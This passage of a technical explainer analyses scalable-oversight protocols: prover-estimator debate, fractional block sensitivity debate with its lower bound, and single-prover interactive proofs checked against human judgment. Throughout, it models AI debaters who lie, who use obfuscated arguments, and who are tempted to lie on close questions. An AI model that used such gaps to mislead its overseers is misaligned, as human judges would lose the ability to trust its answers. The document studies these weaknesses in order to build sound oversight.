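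If every round counted equally, Bob would do better by lying. He would lose 1 by admitting the truth, but only 0.47 by lying consistently (0.2 at the opening and 0.27 at the end).

### What the 2026 version corrects

The June 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is to be true given the answers to earlier subclaims). The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (how likely a subclaim is to be true overall).

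The difference matters when Bob's errors depend on one another. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of three subclaims, all true. If each has at most a 10% chance of being false whatever the answers to the earlier ones, the majority fails at most 2.8% of the time. But Bob can instead say that each of the three pairs has a 5% chance of being false together while the third subclaim is true. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it still has only a 10% chance of being false overall, but the majority now fails 15% of the time.

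This second estimate falls outside a 10% limit on conditional errors, because if one subclaim is false, each of the others has a 50% chance of being false too. Yet Bob loses little by giving it, since Alice can challenge only one subclaim and he is off by only ten percentage points on each, on average. The corrected definition counts such coordinated errors and gives this argument a ρ of 1.5.

Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later published a successor to the protocol, appear to have contributed to the correction, since the new version's acknowledgements list their funding. The new version also ties the growth of the rewards directly to ρ, whereas the 2025 post used a separate growth factor that had to be larger than 2. An appendix proves that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a measure that complexity theorists already used.

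### What the theorem promises

The theorem needs one more condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Alice must have a single strategy that correctly answers the main question, every subclaim in her argument and every basic entry of the underlying proof. The strategy may fail on a small share γ of the questions put to her, and her argument may be unstable on another share γ.

Under these conditions, the theorem has two parts:

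- **Completeness.** There is an honest strategy for Alice that earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any Bob, on all but a share 2γ of the questions.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff over all questions to at most (the share she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Developers can make η as small as they like by allowing a larger Bob.

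Soundness requires neither stability nor provability. If Alice defends a false claim with a fragile argument full of questions nobody can answer, Bob can still keep her payoff low. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Without stability, Alice may lose when she honestly defends a true claim, but she still has nothing to gain from dishonesty.

The guarantee is an average over questions. Alice earns less the more often she is wrong, but the judge may still reach the wrong answer in a given debate. Li and colleagues later replaced it with a guarantee for every question, under which honesty is also a dominant strategy.

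Here the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. Let m be the honest margin, 1/ρ^(d+1), and suppose Alice answers a share w of the questions wrongly. By the soundness part, some Bob can limit her payoff to (1 − w)m + η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to εm and let each player fall short of the best payoff by up to εm, so Alice earns at most (1 − w)m + 2εm. By answering honestly, she would have earned at least m − 2εm, and she can be at most εm short of that. Together, these bounds give w < 5ε. If ε is 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

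Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to her before she changes again. Most earlier experiments gave the two debaters the same role.

Charlie Steiner, a reader of the 2025 post, asked what happens if the judge has a consistent bias, such as doubting every claim that sounds negative. Bob could predict the judge's biased answers and give those, but they may contradict one another. Alice could then catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself. Irving replied that a bias that would spoil a full human evaluation can also spoil a debate, though some protocols may resist some kinds of consistent error.

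### How to build a Bob whom Alice cannot catch

We can't expect Bob to know which subclaims are true, so the proof of soundness only requires that Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth. Computer scientists call this property outcome indistinguishability. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and nobody can predict which ones. A forecaster who says "30%" every day is never exactly right, but nobody can make money by betting against the forecasts.

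The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob's probabilities step by step:

1. Start by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, made out of Alice's own moves, whose average result differs by at least δ between the true answers and random draws from Bob's probabilities.
3. If there is one, raise or lower Bob's probabilities in the direction that shrinks the difference, and adjust them so that they again add up to 1.
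4. Repeat until no such test remains.

This is online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of small corrections when an opponent picks each new test after seeing the latest attempt. It is known to need at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, which is 9 × 128/0.01 = 115,200 for seven subclaims and δ = 0.1. Each of Alice's rewards is one of these tests, so once no test works, she can gain almost nothing beyond her opening reward.

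Nobody can run this procedure, because step 2 requires the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say would take exponential computing power to find. The proof establishes that a fairly small Bob exists. Each correction adds a limited number of operations and calls to Alice's strategy, so the number of corrections limits the size of the finished Bob. Training would have to find this Bob, or a similar one, by another method.

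The theorem measures Bob's size relative to Alice's because he can call her strategy as a subroutine. In a comment on the post, Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that both should have access to the same rules of thumb, for instance because they are the same model, and that Bob might also see Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects that she can navigate some arguments that Bob can't defend against.

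### What it would cost

If ρ is 4 and the debaters split the claim ten times, the honest margin is 4^(−11), or about 2.4 × 10^(−7). An honest Alice can be sure of earning only this much, although the last round can bring a gain or loss of up to 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked by comparing Alice's average payoff with this threshold. But if payoffs have a standard deviation of just 0.01 across debates, developers would need about 1.8 billion debates to measure the average to within one margin.

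Bob's size is a bigger difficulty. The theorem bounds it by

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits. For Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, η has to be a hundredth of the margin, and 1/η² is then about 1.8 × 10^17. Take seven subclaims per split, of which four support the claim, so that ρ is 4. Then q × 2^(3q) is about 15 million and d² is 100. For a question of 1,000 bits, the bound comes to about 3 × 10^29 operations, before any constant factor.

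The whole tree of subclaims has only 7^10, or about 282 million, basic claims at the bottom, so checking all of them would take far less work in this example. The bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d) and the tree as q^d, so for large d the protocol can take less work than checking every basic claim only if q is larger than ρ². For ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims per split.

More subclaims also require more computation, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. With 99 studies, which is few for a majority vote across a whole literature, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89.

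These are upper limits on what Bob might need, and a trained network could need much less. The protocol also compares better with ordinary recursive debate on the number of debates required than on Bob's computation. A Bob who picks subclaims at random at every split finds a single flaw about once in 7^10 (about 280 million) debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that their protocol produces a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates, which is about a million here.

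### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the work should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to be changed. The 2026 version still has the title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

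Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why Barnes didn't see a larger advance. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, or that she might think the mere existence of a small Bob is too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, and that she did not think the new protocol solves the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano. In the physics debates, for instance, an honest debater with a long and fragile argument would still lose.

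Another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes gave the case of arguments in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. As she understood the 2025 definition, the error in a claim must be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which would rule out such arguments.

The corrected definition allows them, but if a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10 and the rewards have to grow tenfold in each round. After d splits, the honest margin shrinks to 1/10^(d+1), while the argument has 10^d basic claims. The protocol then needs about as many debates as there are basic claims to check, so Barnes's objection still holds in substance.

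Barnes also set out what would have to be true for debate to work despite obfuscated arguments. Such arguments might rarely come up, perhaps because debaters find them hard to construct. She thought it plausible that her own method for building them fails if the debaters' knowledge has a certain structure. Alternatively, the honest debater may usually have a short, stable argument for anything it knows. She thought counterexamples to this were easy to find and mentioned one of Christiano's, an AI system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such cases might still be rare. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won if they had made more use of independent lines of evidence.

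Her other hope is for a protocol that can detect when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding. Debaters could quickly find a wrong step in the proof of a primality test, for example, but not in the factoring argument. A protocol that could tell these cases apart would let the judge accept some long and fragile arguments. It would still miss any knowledge in a model that the model can't support with an argument people understand.

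Irving agreed with all of this. He added that scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case. She wanted experimenters to ask, as her own team had, whether judges found the right answer very reliably, not just whether they did significantly better than without a debate.

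### Stable arguments from independent evidence

It is an open question whether honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. The 2025 version describes one way to make an argument stable, adapted from John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice replaces each basic claim with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. At each higher level, she repeats the reasoning several times, each time with fresh evidence, and takes a majority vote over the results.

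This uses up evidence quickly. With nine repetitions at each of three levels, every basic claim needs 9³, or 729, independent pieces of evidence.

The construction fits the 2025 definition but does not carry over directly to the corrected one. Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims and each has 99 pieces of evidence, all favourable. If every piece had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the ten votes failed would be less than 1 in 10^36. But the 2026 rules let Bob give any joint probabilities he likes. He can say that exactly one of the ten votes has failed because 50 of its 99 pieces are wrong. Each piece then has only about a 5% chance of being wrong, yet the main claim is certain to be false. This makes ρ about 20, compared with 10 without the votes.

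Even where voting helps, it needs independent evidence, and the protocol doesn't check for independence. Nine studies that all use the same faulty dataset are one piece of evidence counted nine times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that safety and usefulness then both depend on independence, since Alice could present nine copies of one mistake as nine confirmations. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence for a claim could even tell if they are independent.

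Provability also limits the search for extra evidence. Irving pointed out that rewriting a problem as polynomials over a finite field, as in Shamir's proof, could yield a great deal of independent evidence for any answer. But this evidence would consist of answers to artificial questions that Alice cannot work out, so the theorem would not apply.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, and debaters could prove them in Lean. Claims in the empirical sciences mostly rest on many uncertain findings, and prover-estimator debate could handle those.

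Pfau proposed a test with questions that may fit neither group. The debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X that the judge can't see, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't answer the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof an author would find natural or clear. Pfau saw this as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and he could not say what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

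## Fractional block sensitivity debate: a simpler protocol and a matching lower bound

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems but requires much less of Bob, who never has to estimate whether a subclaim is true. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. If small errors in those answers could overturn her claim, Bob points this out and wins. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

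### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of splits d, a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be, and a formula for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and marks each one true or false. If the formula doesn't turn her marks into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the formula is to errors in her marks. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
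4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her mark for that subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her mark, and Bob wins if not.

People also have to be able to see that the subclaims settle the claim. Alice loses if the rules reject her split, and they may reject a correct one that is hard to check, so she has to look for splits whose logic is obvious.

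Suppose an AI agent has to defend a statistical assumption in a social science study it wrote. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one paper is correct and supports the assumption, and Alice marks 66 of the subclaims true.

If Alice is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 she marked true do not. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66, or 26%, chance of finding a false mark. In the round fractions that Li and colleagues use, Alice marks two thirds of the papers true and at least one sixth of all papers must be falsely marked true, so Bob's chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. Bob ignores the 33 papers that Alice marked false, because any errors there would only strengthen her case.

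### The linear program behind Bob's choice

For a majority vote, Bob can work out his probabilities by counting. Fractional block sensitivity extends the method to any formula. A sensitive block is a group of subclaims with the property that reversing Alice's marks on the whole group, and nowhere else, reverses the formula's result. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0 and solve a linear program, which means finding the best value of a sum under limits that are also sums:

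maximize Σ w_B, where for each subclaim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The largest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. It equals ρ in the definition of stability used for prover-estimator debate.

If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the program would give the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. This number is the ordinary block sensitivity, and *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) describes the fractional measure as a relaxation of it. In a majority vote over three subclaims, all marked true, reversing any two marks changes the result. Any two of these pairs share a subclaim, so the ordinary block sensitivity is 1. With fractional weights, each of the three pairs can have a weight of ½. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the weights on it add up to the limit of 1, and the total over the three pairs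 is 1.5.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same best value. Here, the dual puts weights t_i of at least 0 on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimize Σ t_i, where the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

In the example, a weight of ½ on each subclaim gives every pair a total of 1, and the three weights again add up to 1.5. Allowed block weights can never add up to more than allowed subclaim weights, so two sets with equal totals must both be optimal.

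Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. If Alice's errors change the result, they form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, this is 1/1.5, or two thirds, which is right because at least two of the three marks must be false.

Bob need not pick each subclaim with equal probability. Suppose a claim requires a sound measurement and at least two successes in three trials, and Alice marks all four subclaims true. The claim fails if she is wrong about the measurement or about two of the trials. The dual gives the measurement a weight of 1 and each trial ½, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore picks the measurement 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time, which gives him at least a 40% chance of finding an error however the claim fails. If he picked all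 four equally often, he would find an unsound measurement only 25% of the time. A related robustness condition from Chen and colleagues corresponds to equal weights.

### When one error is enough

Suppose Alice marks only 50 of the 99 papers true. If one of those marks is wrong, there is no longer a majority. Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If Bob sampled one of the 50 at random, he would have a 2% chance of finding a single false mark, and he would have to check all 50 to rule one out. If the agreed limit on ρ is 4, he instead wins by showing that ρ is 50, and nobody has to read a paper.

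An argument in which every step must hold is even more sensitive. If it has 99 steps and Alice marks them all true, ρ is 99, and Bob's best strategy is to pick a step at random.

| Formula and Alice's marks | Fewest errors that overturn her answer | ρ | Bob's chance of reaching an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of 99, 66 marked true | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority of 99, 50 marked true | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
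| All 99 must hold, all marked true | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |
| All 99 must hold, only step 7 marked false | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last row has the same formula as the row above, but Alice now says the argument fails. She can be wrong only if step 7 is sound, so Bob always picks step 7. Under these rules, a long chain of reasoning is therefore hard to defend, but a debater who can name the bad step can easily refute it.

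The factoring example shows how little the protocol helps with a chain. Both halves of the range must be free of factors at every split, so ρ is 2 and Bob does no better than guessing. A limit below 2 would make Alice lose at the first split, but it would also make an honest Alice lose when she used this argument for a prime number.

### Three levels of splitting

The advantage becomes large when the debaters split a claim several times. Suppose a paper's correctness depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those depends on a majority of 99 claims that a person can judge. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4 at every split, a debater defending a false main claim loses at least one debate in 4³ = 64.

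To see why, suppose that Alice's answer is false and that her marks pass both checks. Some of the marks must be wrong, because the formula would otherwise have given the right answer. If we corrected exactly those marks, the formula's result would change, so they form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer. The same reasoning applies at the next split. After d splits, the probability that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least

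(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d),

and the person at the end rejects a false answer.

If a liar wins 63 debates in 64, the judge has to repeat the debate to catch the lie reliably. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can reject Alice's claim after one loss. A false claim has less than a 1% chance of surviving 293 debates. In general, Li and colleagues need about ρ^d log n debates, where n is the length of the question, to make the chance of error shrink as fast as any chosen power of 1/n.

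Each debate ends with one human judgment, so people judge 293 claims at the bottom of the tree instead of 970,299. To be certain, someone would need to confirm only 50 papers, 50 claims for each paper and 50 more for each of those claims, but this would still take 50³ = 125,000 judgments. With six levels instead of three, the tree has about 941 billion claims at the bottom, and about 19,000 debates are enough. Alice also does less work, because she marks only 297 subclaims in each three-level debate, although she must be able to answer any others that Bob might reach.

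These figures assume that human judges never make mistakes at the last step. If they wrongly rejected a correct answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have a 95% chance of losing at least one of her 293 debates. A majority vote among five judges would reduce that chance to about 0.3%, but only if the judges' errors were independent.

### What improves on the earlier protocol

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 version, "We believe such an average-case analysis is necessary," and left the proof as an open question. In the new protocol, a false answer to any question loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), but the judge has to repeat the debate on that question to be confident in the verdict.

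The new protocol also doesn't need Alice to commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his, because honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice and approximately so for Bob. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate against every Bob, so no other strategy could serve her better. If Bob happened to know which paper Alice had lied about, he would do better in a single debate by going straight to it than by sampling. But over 293 debates, sampling defeats any lie more than 99% of the time, so any other strategy could raise his chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

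Obfuscated arguments defeat Bob when he has to find the false subclaim, but in this protocol he needs only the formula and Alice's marks. If 17 of her 66 papers are flawed in ways that neither debater can detect, his chance of picking a flawed one at random is the same as if the flaws were obvious. For a majority vote, a short program with a random number generator could play his part. A trained Bob might do better if he could guess well where the errors were, but the guarantee doesn't depend on his guessing well.

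Bob also has far less to compute for a majority vote over 99 papers. He can get his probabilities from one division, and the factor of 10^89 in the earlier bound disappears. In general, the dual program has one condition for each sensitive block, and even the vote with 66 favourable papers has more than 10^15 blocks of 17. Symmetry makes these easy to handle, but a formula without symmetry could leave Bob with a very large program to solve, and the soundness theorem does not count the time this takes.

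### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given tree of subclaims, no method of checking can use far fewer questions. In their proof, Bob and the judge work together as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and can choose each question to the human-judgment oracle after hearing the earlier answers. Its only restriction is that it can ask the oracle at most m questions.

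The proof compares two worlds. In the first, 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and the checker reads one paper, chosen by any rule. We pick the 17 of those 66 that the checker is least likely to read. The chance that it reads one of them is at most 17/66, or about 26%. The second world is the same except that people would reject those 17 papers, so most papers no longer support the assumption. The checker can detect this change only if it reads one of the 17. If it reads m papers instead of one, its chance of detecting the change is at most m times 26%.

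With several levels, one chooses the least-read papers, then the least-read claims within each of them, and so on down. The share of the checker's attention that falls on the altered claims shrinks by a factor of ρ each time, so m questions reveal the difference with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds must therefore ask at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d

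questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, this is 63 questions, compared with 293 in the debate protocol. For any fixed level of reliability, the two numbers differ only by a constant factor.

The multiplication from level to level was already known in query complexity. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) analysed the effect of nesting a function inside copies of itself in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. Their results also show why the weights have to be fractions. One function of six inputs has an ordinary block sensitivity of 4, but repeated nesting multiplies the block sensitivity by about 4.5 per level. Counting whole blocks at each split would therefore underestimate how sensitive the full argument is.

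The bound is consistent with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can settle very large computations by reading a few dozen bits. The debaters there have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the error before the judge reads anything, whereas the lower bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate likewise needs only one human answer, but its debaters have to work through all q^d claims at the bottom of the tree first.

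### What the lower bound assumes

The claims at the bottom must all be different questions. If all 99 steps of an argument were the same question, one answer would settle them all, but ρ would still be 99.

The tree is also fixed and fully visible to the checker, so the theorem tells us how much work it takes to check the argument in that tree. Alice may know another argument with a smaller ρ for the same conclusion, and she needs only one argument that is stable enough.

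The proof relies most heavily on the assumption that human judgment is a black box. This allows it to change people's answers about 17 papers while leaving every other answer the same. In a real subject, answers often depend on one another. For example, arithmetic determines whether 619 divides 1,051,681, so the answer could not have been different. A checker that treated the 1,024 trial divisions as unrelated questions would need roughly a thousand of them. A primality test is quick because it uses the dependencies among those answers.

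Li and colleagues discuss two ways a future protocol might get past the bound. The first is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. The earlier idea of testing a copy of Alice on a number whose factors Bob secretly knows attempts this, but nobody has turned it into a general protocol. The second is to drop the black-box assumption, as Shamir's method does. Applying that method to human judgment would more or less require reading the code that implements the judgment, which Li and colleagues find implausible. They hope for a milder assumption about how people judge.

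### True claims that still lose

The new protocol covers exactly the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. If 50 of the 99 papers support an assumption, an honest Alice who says that most of them do will lose unless she can find a more robust argument. The same happens with a correct 99-step proof if the limit on ρ is 4. Developers can raise the limit, but then they need more debates. At ρ = 50 and three levels, reaching 99% confidence takes about 576,000 debates, more than the 125,000 judgments needed to confirm the claim with certainty.

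Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural, arguing that one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and would fail if any one judgment were wrong. This is a good reason to doubt a 50 to 49 majority when reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is sound, but a weaker reason to reject a proof whose steps people can check with near certainty. The protocol treats both cases the same way.

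Close cases also give Alice an incentive to lie. Suppose again that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, but Alice falsely answers "no" and marks only 33 of them true. Her answer now rests on 66 papers that supposedly give no support, and 17 of those marks are lies. Since ρ is 3.9, she passes the sensitivity check that the honest answer fails. In a single three-level debate, she might win as often as 63 times in 64, while an honest Alice would always lose. Repeating the debate 293 times cuts the liar's chance to below 1%, which is still better than the honest Alice's zero. The guarantee that honesty is Alice's best strategy therefore applies only where she has a stable argument for the truth. Elsewhere, developers would need to give her another option, such as declining to answer, and reward it more than a lie that occasionally succeeds.

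## Interactive proofs with a single AI: doing without the opponent

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a short program with a random number generator can play Bob when a claim rests on a majority vote. Chen and colleagues remove the second AI system altogether. They object that debate assumes two equally capable systems with proper incentives to argue, and that at least one of them is truthful. They worry most about the assumption of truthfulness, because it depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

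The objection that debate assumes a truthful opponent as strong as the liar is only partly fair. Self-play keeps the debaters equally strong, and training is supposed to produce a truthful one. But a liar can use obfuscated arguments to beat an equally strong truthful debater. In a single-prover protocol, the verifier's checks have to catch a false claim whatever the prover does, so developers don't have to train an opponent.

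### One wrong answer in a thousand

The classical single-prover protocols do not relativize, so they don't cover programs that consult people. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no protocol can cover all such programs. In the ROM, or random oracle model, an independent random draw fixes each of the oracle's answers, so no answer gives a hint about any other. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) stresses that a verifier that may put only a small fraction of the program's questions to the oracle fails even if it can converse with the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

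Suppose Alice runs the program that approves a contract only if reviewers accept all 1,000 clauses, and reviewers would reject only clause 637. She runs it correctly, except that she records an acceptance for that clause. Everything she then tells the verifier is what an honest prover would say if reviewers did accept it, so the verifier can detect the false answer only by asking a person about clause 637. It has to ask 990 questions for a 99% chance of doing so. Questioning Alice further doesn't help, because every other step she took is correct.

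In doubly-efficient debate, Bob searches the 1,000 predictions and names clause 637, so a person answers only one question. Without Bob, nobody does that search, so the verifier needs another reason to believe that a few questions are enough.

### Programs that survive wrong answers

Chen and colleagues find one such reason in robustness. A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the answers it receives are wrong. Some programs choose later questions based on earlier answers, for instance asking about a study's methods only if someone has judged the study relevant. One wrong answer can then change many later questions, but the definition counts only that answer as an error.

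Chen and colleagues consider this a natural condition for fallible human judgment and suggest that many tasks could meet it through redundancy, with several people answering each question and the majority deciding. But voting doesn't make the contract meet the condition, just as it doesn't stabilize such an argument in prover-estimator debate. If 99 people review each clause, Alice has to falsify only 50 of the 99,000 answers, all on clause 637, which is 0.05% compared with 0.1% before. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their intuition about redundancy into a theorem.

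A margin works better when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a program requires at least 66 of 99 papers to support an assumption before it concludes that most do. As in the debate about the same papers, a false conclusion then takes at least 17 false answers, or 17% of the total. But if only 60 papers support the assumption, the prover can't show that most do, even though it's true.

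### Fixing the record and checking a sample

The verifier would like to spot-check a record of all the program's questions and answers. But the record may be too long to read, and Alice could change entries once she knows which ones the verifier wants to see. She could also list questions that the program would never have asked. Chen and colleagues first give a protocol that works even against a prover with unlimited computing power:

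1. Alice runs the program and sorts its questions into levels. Those on the first level depend only on the input, and those on each later level may depend on earlier answers. She sends the verifier a checksum for each level.
2. The two carry out an interactive proof of proximity. In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and rejects if the record is far from every record that would make the program say "yes".
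3. Alice supplies the entries the verifier needs, and the verifier puts those questions to people to check her answers.
4. Further proofs of proximity, working back level by level, show that her questions follow from the earlier answers. An ordinary interactive proof covers the first level.

Each proof of proximity allows small deviations, so without the checksums Alice could use slightly different records in different steps. Two different records within the allowed distance of the same record can't share a checksum, so she has to use the same one throughout. For d levels, the number of human answers is of order d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the verifier's computing time grows with ε times the number of questions. For a billion questions and ε = 1%, that product is ten million.

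A second version is much more efficient but secure only against provers with limited computing power. Alice stores the record in a hash tree, which yields a short fingerprint of the whole record. She can later reveal any entry with a short proof that it was there from the start. She uses a method by Joe Kilian to convince the verifier that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and makes the program output "yes". The verifier then draws 2/ε entries at random, has a person answer the question in each, and rejects if any answer differs from Alice's.

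For ε = 1%, this takes 200 human answers. If at most 1% of Alice's entries are wrong, robustness guarantees that the "yes" is correct. If more than 1% are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 459 answers, this probability falls below 1%. The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the program, so 459 answers save about half of the human work if the program asks 1,000 questions and more than 99.9% if it asks a million.

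Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that one can trust a long argument if a random search would find a flaw in it. The hash tree and Kilian's method make such a search possible even when nobody has read the argument and its author is hostile.

However, the check can also reject an honest Alice. If she predicts each human answer correctly 99% of the time, she passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time, as often as a liar who falsifies 1% of the record. The theorem avoids this problem by letting Alice query the same oracle as the verifier. In practice, the verifier would have to allow a few mismatches, and the program would have to tolerate more errors than an honest Alice usually makes.

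Goldwasser and Kalai remove the back-and-forth for programs that use limited memory. Alice attaches a short proof to her work and updates it after each step, which suits an AI system in a long conversation with a user. The verifier needs on the order of λ/ε human answers, where λ is a security parameter. With a typical λ of 128 and ε = 1%, that is 12,800 answers before any constant factor. Robustness must hold for every intermediate state that Alice certifies, and a robust final output does not guarantee this.

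The verifier in this scheme also needs a secret key, so that Alice can't tell which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that robustness alone can't make such proofs publicly checkable if the public parameters are short and the verifier uses no randomness. Even for a simple majority vote, the number of answers such a verifier checks must grow at least as fast as the number of votes. Outside auditors therefore couldn't check the proof efficiently unless someone trusted them with the key.

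### An oracle that is a polynomial

The second way around the impossibility restricts the oracle instead of the program. Chen and colleagues assume the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O. Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F. G gives the program's questions, so G(1) is the first, G(2) the second, and so on. F gives the answers, so F(z) should equal O(G(z)) for every z. She proves that the program outputs "yes" with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has Alice reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that F(u) = O(G(u)).

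One false answer makes F the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. With 1,000 questions and an O of degree 20, F has degree at most 20,000. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a false F passes with probability at most 20,000/2¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁵, so the verifier would almost certainly catch even the lie about clause 637.

Human judgment doesn't meet this condition, for the same reason that it doesn't fit Shamir's method. The oracle has to answer at G(u), which may not encode anything a person could read. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. But a model that matches people on 99% of questions is still a different oracle, so the verifier would be checking Alice against the model rather than against human judgment.

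A database fits better, because a standard construction turns any table into a polynomial. Take four entries a, b, c and d, stored at the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial

a(1 − x)(1 − y) + b(1 − x)y + cx(1 − y) + dxy

gives the right entry at each address. At the point (2, 3), its value is 2a − 3b − 4c + 6d, which depends on all four entries. For a saved copy of the web, somebody the verifier trusts would therefore have to read the whole copy to answer the one query. A computer could do this for a fixed copy, but the live web keeps changing.

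For databases, Goldwasser and Kalai propose another arrangement, in which the operator digitally signs each question together with its answer, and Alice proves that her record contains only signed answers. Anyone can check her proof without querying the database, and the program doesn't have to be robust. With human judgment, however, people would first have to answer and sign all 1,000 questions about the contract, because Alice can't sign predictions for them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) builds on the impossibility proof to show that, with a random oracle, no such protocol can in general hide a prover's evidence from the verifier. Goldwasser and Kalai report that signed answers also make it possible to hide this evidence.

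### What the opponent still adds

Robustness is a stricter condition than the one in the debate protocol of Li and colleagues. They show that an ε-robust program has a fractional block sensitivity, ρ, of order 1/ε. If a program makes 1,000 queries and ε is 1%, ten wrong answers never change the result, so every sensitive block contains at least 11 answers. If each answer has a weight of 1/10, the weights in every block add up to more than 1 and the total weight is 100, so ρ is at most 100.

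The reverse does not hold. Suppose the earlier claim requires a sound measurement and success in a majority of 999 trials, instead of two out of three. A uniform spot check would have to cover nearly everything to find an error about the measurement. But ρ is just under 3, so Bob's weighted choice has a 99% chance of catching a false claim in 12 debates.

Bob also checks the sensitivity of each split. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, nobody tests whether the program is robust, and if it isn't, a lie can go unnoticed.

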